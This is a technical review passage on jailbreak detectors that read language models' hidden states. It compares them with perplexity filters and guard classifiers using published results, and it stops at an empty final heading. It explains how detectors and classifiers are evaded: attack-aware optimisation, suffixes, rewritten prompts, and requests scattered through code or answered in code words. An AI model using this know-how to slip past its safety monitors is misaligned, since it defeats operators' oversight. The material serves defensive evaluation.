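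An operator who moves a detector to new data also needs its threshold to stay valid. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest with four base models and tested them on OR-Bench. The AUROC fell from 0.88–0.93 to 0.67–0.84. A threshold that caught 90 per cent of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19 to 34 per cent of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, because these scored lower.

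Changing the model had less effect on how well the probes ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. Tsatsos applied the same probes to later versions of each model, including reasoning models trained by DeepSeek, and the AUROC on XSTest changed by less than 0.03. But at the probe's default threshold, the false-alarm rate on OR-Bench's harmless lookalikes rose from 29–42 per cent on the base models to 38–68 per cent on the reasoning models. MLPM's many false alarms on exam questions also occurred on a model that DeepSeek had retrained.

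Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals: MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a linear probe trained on MTK's 1,600 reference prompts. They ran each detector on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using twelve families of published jailbreaks. They set every threshold to give 5 per cent false alarms on 200 Dolly instructions, then measured the false-alarm rate on harmless prompts from real users in ToxicChat.

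| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 24% | 12% | 27% | 25% |
| Linear probe | 20% | 12% | 17% | 16% |
| GradSafe | 8% | 11% | 30% | 26% |
| HiddenDetect | 8% | 7% | 3% | 10% |

MTK flagged two to five times as many harmless prompts as intended, probably because its threshold was set on prompts from Dolly, which also supplies some of the harmless references for MTK and the probe. New Dolly prompts therefore resemble those references unusually closely, and a threshold set on them is too low for harmless prompts from other sources. The small calibration sample does not explain the extra false alarms, because calibrating on equally small samples of ToxicChat prompts gave a lower false-alarm rate.

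WildChat, a second source of real user prompts, gave similar results. Removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference, so mislabelled attacks probably did not cause these results. Thresholds carried over between ToxicChat and WildChat better than they did from Dolly to either, though not exactly.

Azov and colleagues traced most of SALLIE's false alarms on Gemma 3 to two harmless datasets, Dolly and the question set BoolQ.

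Recalibrating MTK on real user prompts reduced its false alarms but also lowered its detection rate. On Llama 2, with a threshold set on Dolly, MTK caught 96.5 per cent of attacks, averaged over the attack families, but flagged 23.6 per cent of ToxicChat's harmless prompts. With a threshold set on ToxicChat, it flagged 5.4 per cent of the harmless prompts and caught 57.0 per cent of attacks. On Llama 3, the same change lowered detection from 93.3 to 74.2 per cent.

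Real prompts can improve the detector as well as its threshold. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that training probes on samples from the setting where they would be used improved them significantly, enough to beat a prompted 70-billion-parameter model. These probes recognise high-stakes conversations, so the gain may differ for jailbreaks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which covers misuse for cyberattacks, still lists changes in the data as a difficult problem for both probes and language-model classifiers.

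### A high AUROC with few detections

Results differ widely between attack families, which an average does not show. The table gives MTK's AUROC and detection rate for five of the twelve families after recalibration to 5 per cent on ToxicChat.

| Attack | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 0.942, 11% | 0.918, 0.2% | 0.981, 100% | 0.850, 3% |
| Zulu | 0.902, 3% | 0.975, 75% | 0.958, 69% | 0.866, 11% |
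| AutoDAN | 0.969, 94% | 0.984, 96% | 0.925, 11% | 0.961, 74% |
| DrAttack | 0.922, 58% | 0.960, 86% | 0.928, 12% | 0.957, 79% |
| PAIR | 0.936, 77% | 0.956, 83% | 0.977, 91% | 0.939, 73% |
| **Mean of all twelve** | 0.935, 57% | 0.962, 74% | 0.943, 61% | 0.912, 55% |

On Llama 2, SAA and PAIR have almost the same AUROC, but MTK caught 11 per cent of SAA prompts and 77 per cent of PAIR prompts. The catch rates differ because the scores are spread differently. The next table illustrates this with two invented families of 100 attacks each and 1,000 harmless prompts. The threshold is set so that 5 per cent of the harmless prompts exceed it.

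| Score | Harmless prompts | Concentrated family | Spread-out family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 50 | 0 | 75 |
| Just below the threshold | 16 | 100 | 5 |
| Middling | 234 | 0 | 20 |
| Low | 700 | 0 | 0 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.942 | 0.942 |
| **Detection rate** | | 0% | 75% |

Each attack in the concentrated family scores higher than all 934 harmless prompts in the two lower bands and, on average, half of the 16 in its own band. That is an average of 942 out of 1,000 harmless prompts, which gives an AUROC of 0.942 even though no attack reaches the threshold. If the operator lowered the threshold slightly, the detector would catch the whole family, with a false-alarm rate of 6.6 per cent.

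The results for SAA on Llama 2 were similar. Detection rose from 11.4 to 100 per cent as the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4 to 7.6 per cent. If attack and harmless scores had followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.942 would have meant a detection rate of about 73 per cent at the original threshold. A small change in the calibration sample could therefore determine whether MTK catches nearly all SAA prompts on Llama 2 or very few. MTK's failure to detect SAA prompts on Llama 3 was less sensitive to such changes.

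SAA's scores may cluster partly because the published SAA prompts all disguise the same request and differ mainly in their suffixes. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built 850 SAA prompts with different requests. MTK still caught only 11 per cent on Llama 2, 0.7 per cent on Llama 3 and 2 per cent on Vicuna. Without the suffixes, it caught 94 per cent on Llama 2 and 97 per cent on Llama 3, so the suffixes were hiding the attacks on those two models. The researchers reused old suffixes without optimising them for the new requests, so some of these prompts may not work as jailbreaks.

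The problem extends beyond MTK and SAA. In 11 of the 16 combinations of detector and model, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of 0.85 or higher but a detection rate below 20 per cent. Without SAA, this was still true of nine combinations, mostly because of requests translated into Zulu.

### Detection at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate

Detection fell much further when the researchers set the thresholds to give a 1 per cent false-alarm rate on ToxicChat. The table shows the mean detection rate over the twelve families.

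| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 12.5% | 17.4% | 16.0% | 36.9% |
| Linear probe | 36.3% | 41.6% | 28.6% | 18.8% |
| GradSafe | 22.0% | 20.0% | 17.8% | 21.3% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.9% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 26.8% |

The linear probe on Llama 3 had the best result, 41.6 per cent. MTK's best result, on Vicuna, somewhat overstates its performance because its false-alarm rate on new prompts was 2.0 per cent there. No internal detector caught more than 10 per cent of SAA prompts on any model, and most caught none.

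Using the same 1,600 examples, the probe did better than MTK on three of the four models at this setting, but MTK did better on three of the four at 5 per cent. The more elaborate method is not clearly better, and the choice depends on how many false alarms an operator can accept.

These averages weight all twelve families equally, although three of them are versions of the same persuasion attack, PAP, with only 19 to 44 prompts each. The rates could be quite different for a service with a different mix of attacks.

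### How much depends on the reference set

MTK's results are uneven partly because of its stored prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues added SAA-style prompts to the stored set in the replacement experiment described earlier, SAA detection on Llama 3 rose from 0.2 to 100 per cent, but detection of other attacks got worse.

The researchers also tried two variants of the SAA-style references, one shuffled and one random. Both again gave 100 per cent SAA detection on Llama 3 and Vicuna. With the random variant, detection was 38 per cent on Llama 2, down from 71 per cent with the original version, and fell to zero on Mistral. A few imitations of an attack may therefore not be enough to detect it.

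A layer mismatch in the published MTK code may explain Mistral's odd results. For Mistral, the code compares a prompt's hidden state at one layer with reference states from the layer next to it. Tehabsim and colleagues kept this mismatch to test the detector as released, so the Mistral results may not reflect how a corrected version would perform.

MTK's published random seeds also look unusually favourable. Each model has a fixed seed, which determines the reference prompts, the test sample and the isolation forest. When the researchers compared these seeds with about 50 others, the published seed gave the highest mean AUROC on three models and the second highest on Llama 2. Seeds picked without looking at the results would do this well about once in three million tries. The researchers do not suggest a reason, but the published AUROCs are close to a best case.

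Mean AUROC varied little between seeds, but detection rates for individual prompt families varied widely. On Mistral, MTK detected every SAA prompt with the published seed, but its median detection rate over 50 seeds was 30 per cent. With every draw of the reference set, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had a detection rate below 20 per cent. Not all of this variation comes from the reference set, because differences between sets were not consistently larger than the uncertainty from sampling the test prompts.

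### Limits of the real-traffic study

ToxicChat and WildChat come from public chatbots, and a medical or programming service would receive different prompts. Software assigned WildChat's "harmless" labels, so some may be wrong. For some models, the researchers adapted GradSafe and HiddenDetect themselves, and these adaptations may perform worse than versions tuned by the original developers.

A missed prompt does not always lead to a successful attack. The researchers checked 40 answers that an automatic judge had classed as harmful, and only three contained help that someone could act on. The detection rates therefore measure how many attack prompts the detectors recognised, not how much harm they prevented. However, the attackers used published jailbreaks and did not try to avoid the detectors, so a determined attacker could lower detection further.

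### A million prompts

The earlier example of a service with a million prompts a day, 1,000 of them attacks, assumed a detection rate of 95 per cent. The results are worse with the measured rates. The first row uses MTK's measured false-alarm rate, and the others assume that the detector meets its target rate exactly.

| Detector and threshold | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are attacks |
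|---|---|---|---|
| MTK on Llama 2, set on Dolly | 965 | 235,764 | 0.4% |
| MTK on Llama 2, 5% false alarms | 570 | 49,950 | 1.1% |
| MTK on Llama 2, 1% false alarms | 125 | 9,990 | 1.2% |
| Linear probe on Llama 3, 1% false alarms | 416 | 9,990 | 4.0% |

At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, MTK raises about 50,500 alarms, of which about 570 are attacks, and misses the other 430 attacks. Blocking every flagged prompt would stop 88 harmless requests for each attack. The stricter threshold hardly improves this ratio, because it cuts the attacks caught by almost the same proportion as the false alarms. The probe's measured false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent would raise the share of alarms that are real attacks to about 9 per cent.

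## Prompts optimised against the model or the detector

Nearly all the detection rates so far come from attacks that were not designed to avoid the detector. A search for an optimised suffix, for example, keeps whatever makes the model more likely to comply, regardless of how far the resulting prompt lies from the reference set. In an attack-aware test, the attacker knows how the detector works and looks for a prompt that both succeeds and gets a low score.

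A detector that catches prompts optimised against the model may still miss prompts optimised against the detector. Suppose an attacker can disguise a request in 1,000 ways that all make the model comply, and the detector's scores for them follow a bell curve with an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 1. If the detector flags scores above 5, it catches 99.9 per cent of such prompts, so it will almost certainly catch an attacker who picks one at random. But there is a 74 per cent chance that at least one of the 1,000 scores below 5, and an attacker who can compute the scores will find it.

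Derya and Sunar (2026) point out in *Revisiting JBShield* that research since late 2024 has shown that attackers with enough access can evade detectors that read hidden states, including Mahalanobis detectors.

### MTK and four earlier detectors

Zhang and colleagues tested MTK and four earlier detectors against an attacker with full access to the model and the detector. They adapted the attack to each detector and again set its threshold to give a 5 per cent false-alarm rate on Dolly. The table compares the resulting detection rates with the earlier rates for ordinary optimised suffixes.

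| Detector | Ordinary suffixes, Llama 2 | Attack-aware, Llama 2 | Attack-aware, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 0% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 0% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 0% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 85% |

The four earlier detectors missed nearly all the prompts, and most of those they missed were working jailbreaks. On Vicuna, between 81 and 92 per cent of the prompts optimised against these detectors made the model comply. MTK missed far fewer, although its miss rate on Llama 2 rose from 5 to 24 per cent.

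Zhang and colleagues estimate that 17 per cent of the attacks on Llama 2 and 13 per cent of those on Vicuna worked without MTK detecting them. They multiplied the share that worked by the share that MTK missed (0.72 × 0.24 for Llama 2), which is correct only if whether an attack works is unrelated to whether MTK misses it. If every attack that MTK missed had worked, the figures would be 24 and 15 per cent.

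This matters more for some of the other attacks they tried. They tested 27 versions on Llama 2 and report that at most 19 per cent of prompts in any version both worked and escaped detection, again multiplying the success rate by the miss rate. In one version, 38 per cent of the prompts worked and MTK missed 48 per cent, so the true share that did both could be anywhere from 0 to 38 per cent. MTK's detection rate averaged 85 per cent across the 27 versions, but that includes six in which the attack never made the model comply and MTK flagged every prompt.

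The tests on Llama 2 may also have been small. For two of the three types of attack, 17 of the 18 reported detection rates match a whole number of prompts out of 21 (16/21 is 0.76, for example). This would be very unlikely if each test had used the 500 attack prompts that the paper describes for its comparison of detectors. If MTK's 76 per cent is 16 out of 21, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 89 per cent.

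The choice of threshold also favours MTK. Thresholds set on Dolly caused many false alarms when Tehabsim and colleagues tried them on real traffic, and a stricter threshold to reduce those alarms would let more of the attack-aware prompts through.

Finally, MTK is hard to test against optimised prompts. Its score depends on ranks and random splits, so it does not change smoothly as the hidden states change, and the researchers had to aim their attacks at approximations of the score. An attack may therefore have failed because the approximation was poor rather than because MTK is hard to evade.

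### Representation Trajectory Verification

Derya and Sunar show that a defence's own attack-aware test can mislead. JBShield's developers had reported that no attack-aware prompts succeeded against it on Llama-3-8B, but Derya and Sunar built a stronger attack that succeeded 46 per cent of the time on average over five configurations. JBShield can also alter the model's hidden states when it detects a jailbreak, but even with this component, up to 31 per cent of attacks succeeded. When the detector was recalibrated with more or fewer examples, 44 to 64 per cent of attacks still got past it.

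They then designed a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), which they published in May 2026. It works as follows:

1. At layers 18, 25 and 32 of Llama-3-8B, RTV computes a refusal direction from the difference between the average hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts.
2. For each of the prompt's last five tokens, it measures the cosine similarity between the token's hidden state and the refusal direction at each of the three layers. This gives 15 numbers, which the paper calls a fingerprint.
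3. It fits one mean and covariance matrix to the fingerprints of 100 harmless prompts and another to those of 100 plainly worded harmful requests, using Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage.
4. It measures the new prompt's Mahalanobis distances d₀ and d₁ to the harmless and harmful groups, and uses the smaller one as the score: M = min(d₀, d₁).

RTV raises an alarm when M exceeds a threshold, meaning the prompt resembles neither group. A jailbreak at distances 7 and 8 scores 7. A plain request for bomb-making instructions might be at distances 12 and 2.5, so it would score only 2.5 and raise no alarm. RTV therefore detects only prompts that disturb the usual pattern and relies on the model to refuse plain harmful requests.

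The short fingerprint avoids the shortage of data that affects Mahalanobis distance on full hidden states, because a covariance matrix for 15 numbers has only 120 distinct entries. In Derya and Sunar's tests, 20 prompts of each kind were enough to detect at least 97 per cent of the attacks on JBShield.

With the full calibration set, RTV had an AUROC of 0.99 on 164 of those attacks. It caught all of them at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, and 81 per cent of them at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. But Derya and Sunar designed RTV after studying how these attacks affected the hidden states, so this result does not show how well RTV handles unfamiliar attacks. The harmless prompts for both calibration and testing came from Alpaca. Flagging a plain harmful request as an attack also counted as a false alarm. With equal numbers of harmless and plain harmful prompts, an overall false-alarm rate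 of 5 per cent could mean a rate as high as 10 per cent on the harmless prompts.

The more important test used attackers who knew RTV's fingerprint, stored statistics and threshold. The better of two attacks succeeded on 7 of 100 requests and took about 13 times as much computation as the attack on JBShield. Derya and Sunar compare this with the 53 per cent success rate of their best attack on JBShield, but that rate excludes 12 requests for which the attack produced no candidate prompt. Counting these as failures lowers it to 47 per cent. The difference is still large, although with a sample of 100 the true success rate against RTV could be roughly 3 to 14 per cent.

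Most attempts against RTV used most of the computation the researchers allowed. An attacker with more computation might succeed more often, but the successful attempts usually finished early, which suggests that the benefit would be limited.

Fluent jailbreaks may be a bigger weakness than suffixes optimised against the detector. RTV caught only 58 per cent of PAIR prompts and 72 per cent of AutoDAN prompts, with 50 prompts in each test, even though neither attack was designed to evade it. The 7 per cent figure is therefore clearly not an upper limit on what can get past the detector, but the paper does not report how many of the missed prompts made the model comply.

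### Whether consistency across layers is harder to fake

The MTK and RTV papers both argue that their detectors resist prompts optimised to evade them by following a prompt's hidden state through several layers. The attacker has to make the prompt look harmless throughout the model and still get a harmful answer. Since each layer transforms the hidden state, a change that hides the attack at one layer may not hide it at the next.

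Derya and Sunar's measurements give this argument some support. The prompts that evaded JBShield had similarities near zero at layer 18, which placed them between the harmless and harmful groups. By layer 32 they had moved towards the harmful group, so the attack had disguised them at one depth without fully controlling the later layers.

However, layers do not provide independent evidence, because a change at one layer carries over to the next. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, show how much a formal argument can depend on independence. Their detector, AEGIS, looks for prompt injections. Each of L layers votes on whether the text contains one, and AEGIS raises an alarm if at least Γ layers vote yes. If each layer wrongly votes yes on at most a share β of harmless texts, and the layers' errors are independent, then

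false-alarm rate ≤ exp( −2L (Γ/L − β)² )

With seven layers, a majority of four and an error rate of 10 per cent per layer, the bound is 4.5 per cent, and the exact rate is 0.3 per cent if the layers make errors independently. If all seven layers made the same mistakes, voting would leave the error rate at 10 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that the layers' errors may not be independent.

The paper also proves that small changes to the hidden states cannot overturn the vote. But this theorem covers only attackers who try to make harmless text trigger an alarm, not those who try to hide a real injection. In experiments, AEGIS missed about 0.2 per cent or less of the injections in each of eight published attacks. The paper's text gives a false-alarm rate of 0.29 per cent, but the reported accuracy fits the 2.9 per cent in the results table. None of the eight attacks targeted AEGIS, so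 the experiments do not test whether agreement between layers is hard to fake.

Reading many layers is not enough to protect a detector from attack-aware prompts. HiddenDetect combined 14 layers in the text tests, and these prompts still reduced its detection rate to 4 per cent or less. It adds its similarities together, so a low value at one layer can offset a high value at another, whereas MTK and RTV check whether the whole pattern is normal. That may explain why they did better, but neither paper compares single-layer and multi-layer versions of the same score in an attack-aware test, which would be the most direct way to find out.

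Derya and Sunar also propose that the attacker's two aims conflict, because stopping the model from refusing requires a low or negative similarity at layer 18, while looking harmless to RTV requires a positive one. Their measurements do not fit this explanation well. Harmless prompts, which the model answers, have positive similarities at that layer, and harmful requests have negative ones. Moving a prompt towards the harmless group could therefore serve both aims. The low success rate is more plausibly due to the difficulty of matching all 15 numbers at once, unless the attacks were too weak.

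A prompt can also look normal across layers without being optimised against the detector. MTK, for example, missed most SAA prompts on three of four models. Kadali and Papalexakis warn that attacks that spread their influence thinly over many layers could escape their layer-based defence. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack might keep a jailbreak close to harmless examples throughout the model. *TrajGuard* describes evasion by an attacker with full access as an open challenge.

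The evidence for consistency across layers is promising but limited. The favourable attack-aware results come from the papers that introduced MTK and RTV, which tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters against a few variants of one suffix attack.

### Access to the model or only to a chat window

The attack-aware tests of MTK and RTV assume an attacker who can see everything. Someone attacking a service built on an open model may come close to this. They can download the model, rebuild the detector from published code and public datasets, and test prompts privately, so the operator sees only the finished prompt. A secret reference set might make such an attack harder, but neither paper tests that.

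An attacker who only wants an answer that the open model can give doesn't need to evade the detector, because they can run their own copy without one. Evasion is worth the effort when the service offers something the downloadable model lacks, such as private documents, connected tools or a further-trained version of the model.

An attacker who has only a chat window cannot compute the detector's score and has to infer from the service's replies whether a prompt was flagged. Each attempt also risks an alarm, and an operator who monitors accounts or batches of requests can link that alarm to others. Prompts optimised on an open model sometimes work on closed ones too, but neither Zhang and colleagues nor Derya and Sunar tested whether the ability to evade a detector also carries over.

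Attackers can evade a detector without access to its internals. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks. The selected probe missed 2.4 per cent of prompts made with known jailbreak methods, but 42 per cent of new prompts that another language model had rewritten without that access. An automatic check confirmed that the rewritten prompts led to harmful answers. Two other probes missed only 4 and 14 per cent of the rewritten prompts but flagged 44 and 14 per cent of very long harmless prompts, respectively. The researchers conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

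These probes are trained classifiers, so the exact figures may not apply to distance detectors. But at a miss rate of 42 per cent, an attacker who keeps rewriting a request would probably need only a few attempts to evade detection.

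## Comparison with perplexity filters and guard classifiers

An operator can also screen a prompt by its text. A perplexity filter flags text that a language model finds very improbable, and a guard classifier is a separate model that judges whether a text is safe. Both catch some attacks that hidden-state detectors miss. The laboratories that have described their own systems combine hidden states with a text classifier.

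### Perplexity filters

As a language model reads a prompt, it can give each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity summarises these probabilities for a text of n tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(i) )

Here p(i) is the probability of token i. If every token had a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10.

Suppose a jailbreak has 80 ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 1/10, followed by a 20-token optimised suffix whose tokens each have a probability of 1/1,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 25, because the ordinary tokens bring down the average. A windowed filter avoids this averaging by scoring short stretches separately and keeping the highest value. In this example, a ten-token window inside the suffix has a perplexity of 1,000.

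Tehabsim and colleagues tested a windowed filter on the same twelve attack families as the four internal detectors. The table gives the filter's detection rates with thresholds set on real user prompts. SAA adds a suffix found by search to a fixed template.

| Model | SAA, 1% false alarms | Other eleven families, 1% | All twelve, 1% | All twelve, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100% | 10% | 17% | 25% |
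| Llama 3 | 100% | 8% | 16% | 23% |
| Mistral | 100% | 4% | 12% | 21% |
| Vicuna | 25% | 7% | 9% | 12% |

At the 1 per cent setting, the filter caught every SAA prompt on three models, while the internal detectors caught almost none. On the two Llama models, the suffix that helps these prompts evade MTK also makes them easy for the filter to detect. The filter's average on Llama 2 was higher than MTK's 12.5 per cent only because of SAA.

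The filter caught few of the other attacks, and its mean AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.60. Most jailbreaks are fluent text, with perplexity no higher than that of an ordinary question. Goren, Katz and Wolf (2026) measured how often attacks succeeded with and without a perplexity filter in *AlignTree*. In their main results for three models, the filter never lowered the success rate of PAIR or AutoDAN by more than one percentage point. Their detector, which reads hidden states, cut PAIR's success rate from 51 to 6 per cent on Qwen2.5-0.5B and from 36 to 10 per cent on Gemma 3 12B, although its training data included other PAIR prompts.

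A perplexity filter also needs calibration on realistic traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues' filter flagged 12 to 17 per cent of harmless ToxicChat prompts when its thresholds were set to flag 5 per cent of harmless Dolly prompts.

### Guard classifiers on eight datasets

Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared MLPM, their multi-layer Mahalanobis detector, with five guard classifiers. The table shows each method's average F1 score, out of 100, over eight datasets and its individual scores on four of them.

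| Detector | Average | OpenAI moderation | ToxicChat | WildJailbreak | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLPM on OLMo 2 7B | 90.2 | 74.2 | 76.5 | 97.6 | 96.9 |
| WildGuard | 88.9 | 72.3 | 70.1 | 97.1 | 95.3 |
| MLPM on Llama 8B | 88.3 | 72.9 | 69.2 | 94.7 | 97.4 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 | 85.6 | 77.6 | 73.3 | 96.8 | 85.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.6 | 79.1 | 54.1 | 67.8 | 88.5 |
| Aegis-Guard | 78.8 | 76.4 | 75.6 | 75.4 | 81.5 |
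| ShieldGemma 9B | 73.1 | 77.6 | 68.1 | 59.9 | 82.4 |

MLPM did better than WildGuard on OLMo 2 and slightly worse on Llama, Mistral and Qwen3. WildGuard dates from 2024, so the results do not show how MLPM compares with newer guards.

WildGuard is the fairest comparison because it and MLPM were both trained on WildGuardMix. The other guards were trained on different data, with different definitions of harm. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained MLPM on the Aegis dataset instead, its average fell by 6 to 8 points, to between 79.9 and 82.5. That is still above the 78.8 of Aegis-Guard, which was trained on the same data, but well below WildGuard's average. Much of MLPM's lead over the weaker guards therefore comes from its training data.

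MLPM's remaining errors mostly involve subtle kinds of harm. On WildGuardMix, all four versions of MLPM misclassified 24 per cent of the prompts about social stereotypes and 17 per cent of those about fraud and other illegal activities. No prompt about violence or cyberattacks was misclassified by all four.

In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a small neural network on the final-layer, last-token states of Llama 3.1 8B. On AEGIS 2.0, its F1 was 83.5, compared with 81.9 for WildGuard and 77.3 for Llama Guard 3. On BeaverTails, it scored 82.7, below WildGuard's 84.4 and the 89.9 of BeaverDam, another guard. The guards' scores come from other papers, and the network had the advantage of being trained separately on each dataset it was tested on, which most of the guards lacked. The network also reached an F1 of 99.1 on WildJailbreak, but only on that collection's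 plainly worded prompts, so the study does not test detection of jailbreaks.

### Where guards win and lose

Comparing F1 scores does not hold the false-alarm rate fixed. Fomin compared a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B with three text-based safeguards, adjusting the probe's threshold to match each safeguard's false-alarm rate. The safeguards were Llama Guard 3, which judges whether content is harmful; Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier for jailbreaks and injected instructions; and Llama 3.1 8B itself, prompted to judge each input. The table gives the detection rates.

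| Attack | Llama Guard 3 | Probe, 3.0% false alarms | Prompt Guard 2 | Probe, 0.4% | Llama as judge | Probe, 4.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 97% | 64% | 37% | 46% | 86% | 67% |
| Jailbreaks | 29% | 56% | 49% | 20% | 60% | 63% |
| Instructions hidden in documents | 27% | 60% | 37% | 21% | 7% | 65% |
| Instructions hidden in tool results | – | 88% | – | 24% | 22% | 95% |
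| Attempts to extract a password | 15% | 54% | 100% | 12% | 32% | 63% |

Llama Guard was far better than the probe on plain harmful requests, which its developers trained it to recognise. Fomin's Mahalanobis detector, at 70 per cent, was also well behind Llama Guard on these requests. The probe was much better than Llama Guard on jailbreaks and hidden instructions. However, at a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, Prompt Guard caught more than the probe in every category they shared except plain harmful requests.

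The comparison favors the guards in one respect, because Fomin always withheld the test collection from the probe's training data but could not control what the guards had been trained on. It also favors the probe, since Llama Guard was not designed to find instructions hidden in emails.

A language model's performance as a judge depends heavily on its prompt. In a separate test of hidden instructions, the judge's detection rate ranged from 11 to 93 per cent across four versions of its prompt. The version that caught 93 per cent also flagged 19 per cent of harmless prompts, including 91 per cent of the harmless emails in one collection.

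### Computation, memory and access

A guard has to read the whole prompt again. This doubles the computation needed to read the prompt if the guard is as large as the guarded model, but adds about 2 per cent if the guarded model is 50 times larger. Goren and colleagues count two extra passes for Llama Guard, ten for SmoothLLM and 20 for AutoDefense, in which several language models discuss the prompt. They count none for a perplexity filter or for their own detector.

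Chrabąszcz and colleagues estimate that MLPM adds less than 0.001 per cent to the computation needed to read a prompt. They estimate that it needs about 768 kilobytes of memory for a 32-layer model, compared with about 16 gigabytes for a typical guard classifier. That is 24 kilobytes per layer, enough for three vectors of 4,096 numbers but not for a covariance matrix, which would take about 34 megabytes. The memory estimate can therefore be right only if each layer works as a linear probe.

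Nearest-neighbour detectors need far more memory. At two bytes per number, MTK's reference set takes about 420 megabytes. SALLIE's full-length vectors for Gemma 3 would take about 5.6 gigabytes, a third of the memory a guard classifier needs.

The time saved can matter more to users than the computation saved. Khatri and colleagues report that their network ran in under a millisecond, and they cite measurements of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for various guards.

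A business that rents access to a closed model can still run a guard classifier or a perplexity filter. Fomin suggests that it could also run a small open model alongside the closed one and read the small model's hidden states. Paying for this second model would remove most of the cost advantage.

A guard also keeps working when the operator replaces the guarded model, but a hidden-state detector has to be refitted and recalibrated. The detector's performance varies with the model. MLPM's average F1 was 84.8 on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 90.5 on one with 70 billion.

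### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind use

Anthropic began with classifiers that read only text. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this earlier system increased computation by 23.7 per cent and the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Attackers got past it by scattering a request through a block of code, or by having the model answer in code words that looked harmless when read without the prompt.

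Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a successor that also reads hidden states. It works in three steps:

1. A linear probe scores Claude's hidden states throughout the conversation, including while Claude is answering. The system smooths the scores so that one odd token cannot trigger an alarm.
2. If the score passes a threshold, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained as a classifier reads the prompt and the answer together.
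3. The system computes a final score of 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score, and refuses if this is too high.

If the probe's score were 2 and the classifier's were −4, the final score would be −0.7. With a threshold of zero, the conversation would continue. A false alarm from the probe therefore often leads only to a second check.

The researchers ran the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of the traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05 per cent of queries. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-alarm rate cannot be much higher than that. The system needed about a fortieth of the computation of a single classifier reading every conversation in full, and Anthropic puts the added computation at roughly 1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.

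The fall in refusals from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent overstates the effect of the new design, because the older design refused only 0.073 per cent of production traffic when the researchers rebuilt it for their comparison. A two-stage system without a probe refused 0.036 per cent, but cost eight times as much to run as the final system.

People paid to break the final system found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the rebuilt older system. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The improvement is plausible, but one vulnerability is too few to measure it well.

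These results are much better than those of the published distance detectors, but the task is narrower. Anthropic's system covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and few harmless conversations resemble conversations about these weapons. It was also trained on a large labelled dataset and can act while the model is answering.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* covers another single subject, cyberattacks, with probes that read only the user's input. Google DeepMind compared these probes with Gemini models instructed to judge the same prompts. The table shows error rates for the probe Google DeepMind selected and three of the Gemini judges.

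| Classifier | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 10.6% | 33.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7% | 25.5% | 11.4% | 10.6% | 41.8% |

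The probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than any of the judges, but it missed twice as many rewritten attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Running the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language model.

Google DeepMind also tested combining a probe with a language model, using two thresholds for the probe's score. The system accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends only the rest to the language model. One such combination had a lower overall error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. The findings informed the probes now running in Gemini, but the paper gives no false-alarm rate for the live service.

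Both laboratories use trained probes rather than distance scores. Neither justifies this choice with a direct comparison, and the published evidence is mixed. Fomin's trained probe was more accurate overall than the Mahalanobis detector on unfamiliar collections. But Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared the two methods using a single layer and the same training data, and the Mahalanobis classifier had a higher average F1 on three of four models than logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe. Distance scores are attractive when labelled examples are scarce, which is less of a problem for a large laboratory.

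### When a second detector helps

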